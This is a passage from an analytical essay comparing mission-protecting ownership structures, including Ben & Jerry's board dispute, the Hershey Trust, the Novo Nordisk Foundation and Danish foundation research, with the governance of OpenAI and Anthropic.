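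Magnum says it followed the merger agreement and ordinary good practice, and it accuses Mittal of misconduct. Her side disputes the accusation, and she has sued Unilever for defamation. Term limits are a sensible remedy for overseers who choose one another and might otherwise stay for life, but applying one to past service removed people who were suing the owner. In Ben & Jerry’s Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026), the directors' side relies on the clause that forbids removal without a majority's written request. A director made ineligible by a term limit loses the seat, whether or not that legally counts as removal.

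On 21 August 2026 a federal judge, P. Kevin Castel, dismissed seven of the ten claims in the board's suit and part of an eighth. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry’s Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), he held that the merger agreement's "plain meaning" gave neither the independent directors nor the charity a right to sue on the company's behalf, even over who sits on its board. On that account, the ruling did not decide whether the term limit broke the agreement, but the former directors cannot enforce in the company's name what they thought was a promise. Some claims about control and money are continuing.

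Five days later, Ben & Jerry's (2026) announced three new independent directors, including a civil rights lawyer who specialises in free speech. It said a search firm had helped select them. Cohen says Magnum had no authority to appoint them, while a company spokeswoman says Magnum was not involved, according to Nieuws.nl's *Oprichter Ben & Jerry's niet blij met nieuwe directeuren ijsmerk*. The new directors' careers suggest that they care about the mission, but they also know what happened to the last board that fought the owner.

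Before these removals, *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025) found that the board's formal control was "surprisingly resilient" and protected the mission much better than contractual promises about how to run the business. The removals are strong evidence against that finding. Van den Hoek's warning that founders can rarely reverse the effects of giving up ownership has held up better.

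The weak point was that the owner could change who qualified as a director. A trust or foundation that can choose directors therefore also needs a veto over the rules on terms, codes of conduct and the size of the board. Before the listing, Anthropic's charter covered part of this by requiring the Trust's consent to change the number of directors, unless the Trust elected at least half of any new ones. At OpenAI, holders of two-thirds of the votes outside the Foundation can remove up to a third of the directors in any 12 months, but the Foundation chooses the replacements.

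### Hershey and Novo Nordisk

The Hershey Trust holds about 80% of the votes in the Hershey chocolate company and appoints all its directors. It spends its income on a school for children from poor families. In July 2002 the trustees proposed to sell their controlling stake, so that the school's money would depend less on one company. People in Hershey, Pennsylvania, feared for their jobs. The state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, obtained a court order to stop the sale. In September the trustees abandoned the sale, although the chewing gum maker Wrigley had offered about $12.5 billion for the company.

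In a 2008 study cited by Fried and Reiter, the law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff found that the plan to sell raised the share price by over 25%, after allowing for wider market movements, and that its cancellation lowered the price by nearly 12%. They estimated that blocking the sale cost stockholders about $2.7 billion, including roughly $850 million lost by the trust that could have gone to the school. Share prices cannot measure what the town gained by keeping its main employer.

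The trustees had the votes, but an attorney general overruled them within weeks. This supports the claim that public officials can stop a charity from giving up control of a company, but it also shows that an official may be protecting somebody other than the charity's beneficiaries. An attorney general reviewing a sale of OpenAI might likewise care more about jobs in California than about the safety of OpenAI's models.

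The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls a large majority of the votes in Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The foundation's first stated aim is to give the company a stable basis for business and research. It also aims to support medical research, hospitals and humanitarian work. In 2025 the company was losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly, and its share price had fallen sharply. The foundation wanted to replace more directors than the board would accept, and to replace them sooner. In October the chairman, Helge Lund, and six other directors announced that they would leave. The next month shareholders elected the foundation's chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen, to lead the company's board.

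The foundation replaced most of the board's independent members in under a month, and the staff did not threaten to leave. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, could not permanently remove Sam Altman. The foundation wanted the company to compete harder, so investors and employees had much less to fear from it than OpenAI's had from their board. Minority shareholders who disagreed with the foundation could do little except sell.

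### Research on foundation-owned companies

Foundations control many large Danish companies, including the brewer Carlsberg. In 2004 Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, and Caspar Rose found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed no worse financially than the other companies listed there. Economic theory suggests that foundation-owned companies should do badly, because nobody at the top gets rich by running them well. In a broader comparison with other Danish companies in 2018, Thomsen and other colleagues found that foundation-owned ones changed managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. They also scored higher on an index of long-term thinking in finance, investment and employment.

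It is hard to tell how much of this the foundations caused. Founders usually give a company to a foundation only after it has succeeded. These companies also survive partly because a foundation that refuses to sell prevents a takeover. A conventional company that a rival buys at a good price might count as not having survived, even though its owners did well.

A 2021 study by Henry Hansmann and Thomsen avoids some of this difficulty by comparing foundation-owned companies with each other. It used data on 113 Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 and measured "managerial distance", or how separate a foundation's leadership is from the company's. Companies with greater distance tended to perform better financially. This doesn't prove that separation helps, because well-run foundations may prefer to keep their distance. Still, it is some evidence against largely overlapping boards like OpenAI's.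 Novo Nordisk and its foundation became less separate in 2025, when their boards began sharing a chairman.

### How far the comparison goes

The Hershey Trust and the Novo Nordisk Foundation depend on profits, so they are poor evidence on whether mission control protects safety. Suppose a trust like Hershey's owned 30% of Larkfield and ran a school on the dividends. If delaying a model's release by three months cut profits by $150 million, the trust's share of the loss would be $45 million. Its trustees would have much the same reason as the investors to release the model on time. OpenAI's Foundation has mixed incentives, since its mission may require such a delay but its grants depend partly on its stake in the company.

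Patience is the quality of foundation ownership most likely to carry over to AI companies. An owner that thinks in decades may pay for safety research that takes ten years to prove useful, or avoid a scandal that would hurt the company later. But to prevent harm to people who will never do business with it, an AI company might have to give up a large part of its revenue within weeks while a rival takes its customers. The Danish studies did not test whether foundations would accept such a loss.

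Ben & Jerry's directors faced a conflict between mission and profit, but had weaker powers than OpenAI's Foundation. They could not appoint the chief executive or direct the staff. The company was also a small part of a group worth about $150 billion, which could end the conflict by disposing of the business. OpenAI's investors cannot end a conflict that way, so they have more reason to fight for control and, if they fail, to sell their shares.

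The AI companies' structures are also newer. Anthropic's Trust has existed for about three years and OpenAI's present structure for about one, while the arrangement at Ben & Jerry's operated for 21 years before its first public crisis. Anyone judging it in 2020 would probably have called it a success.
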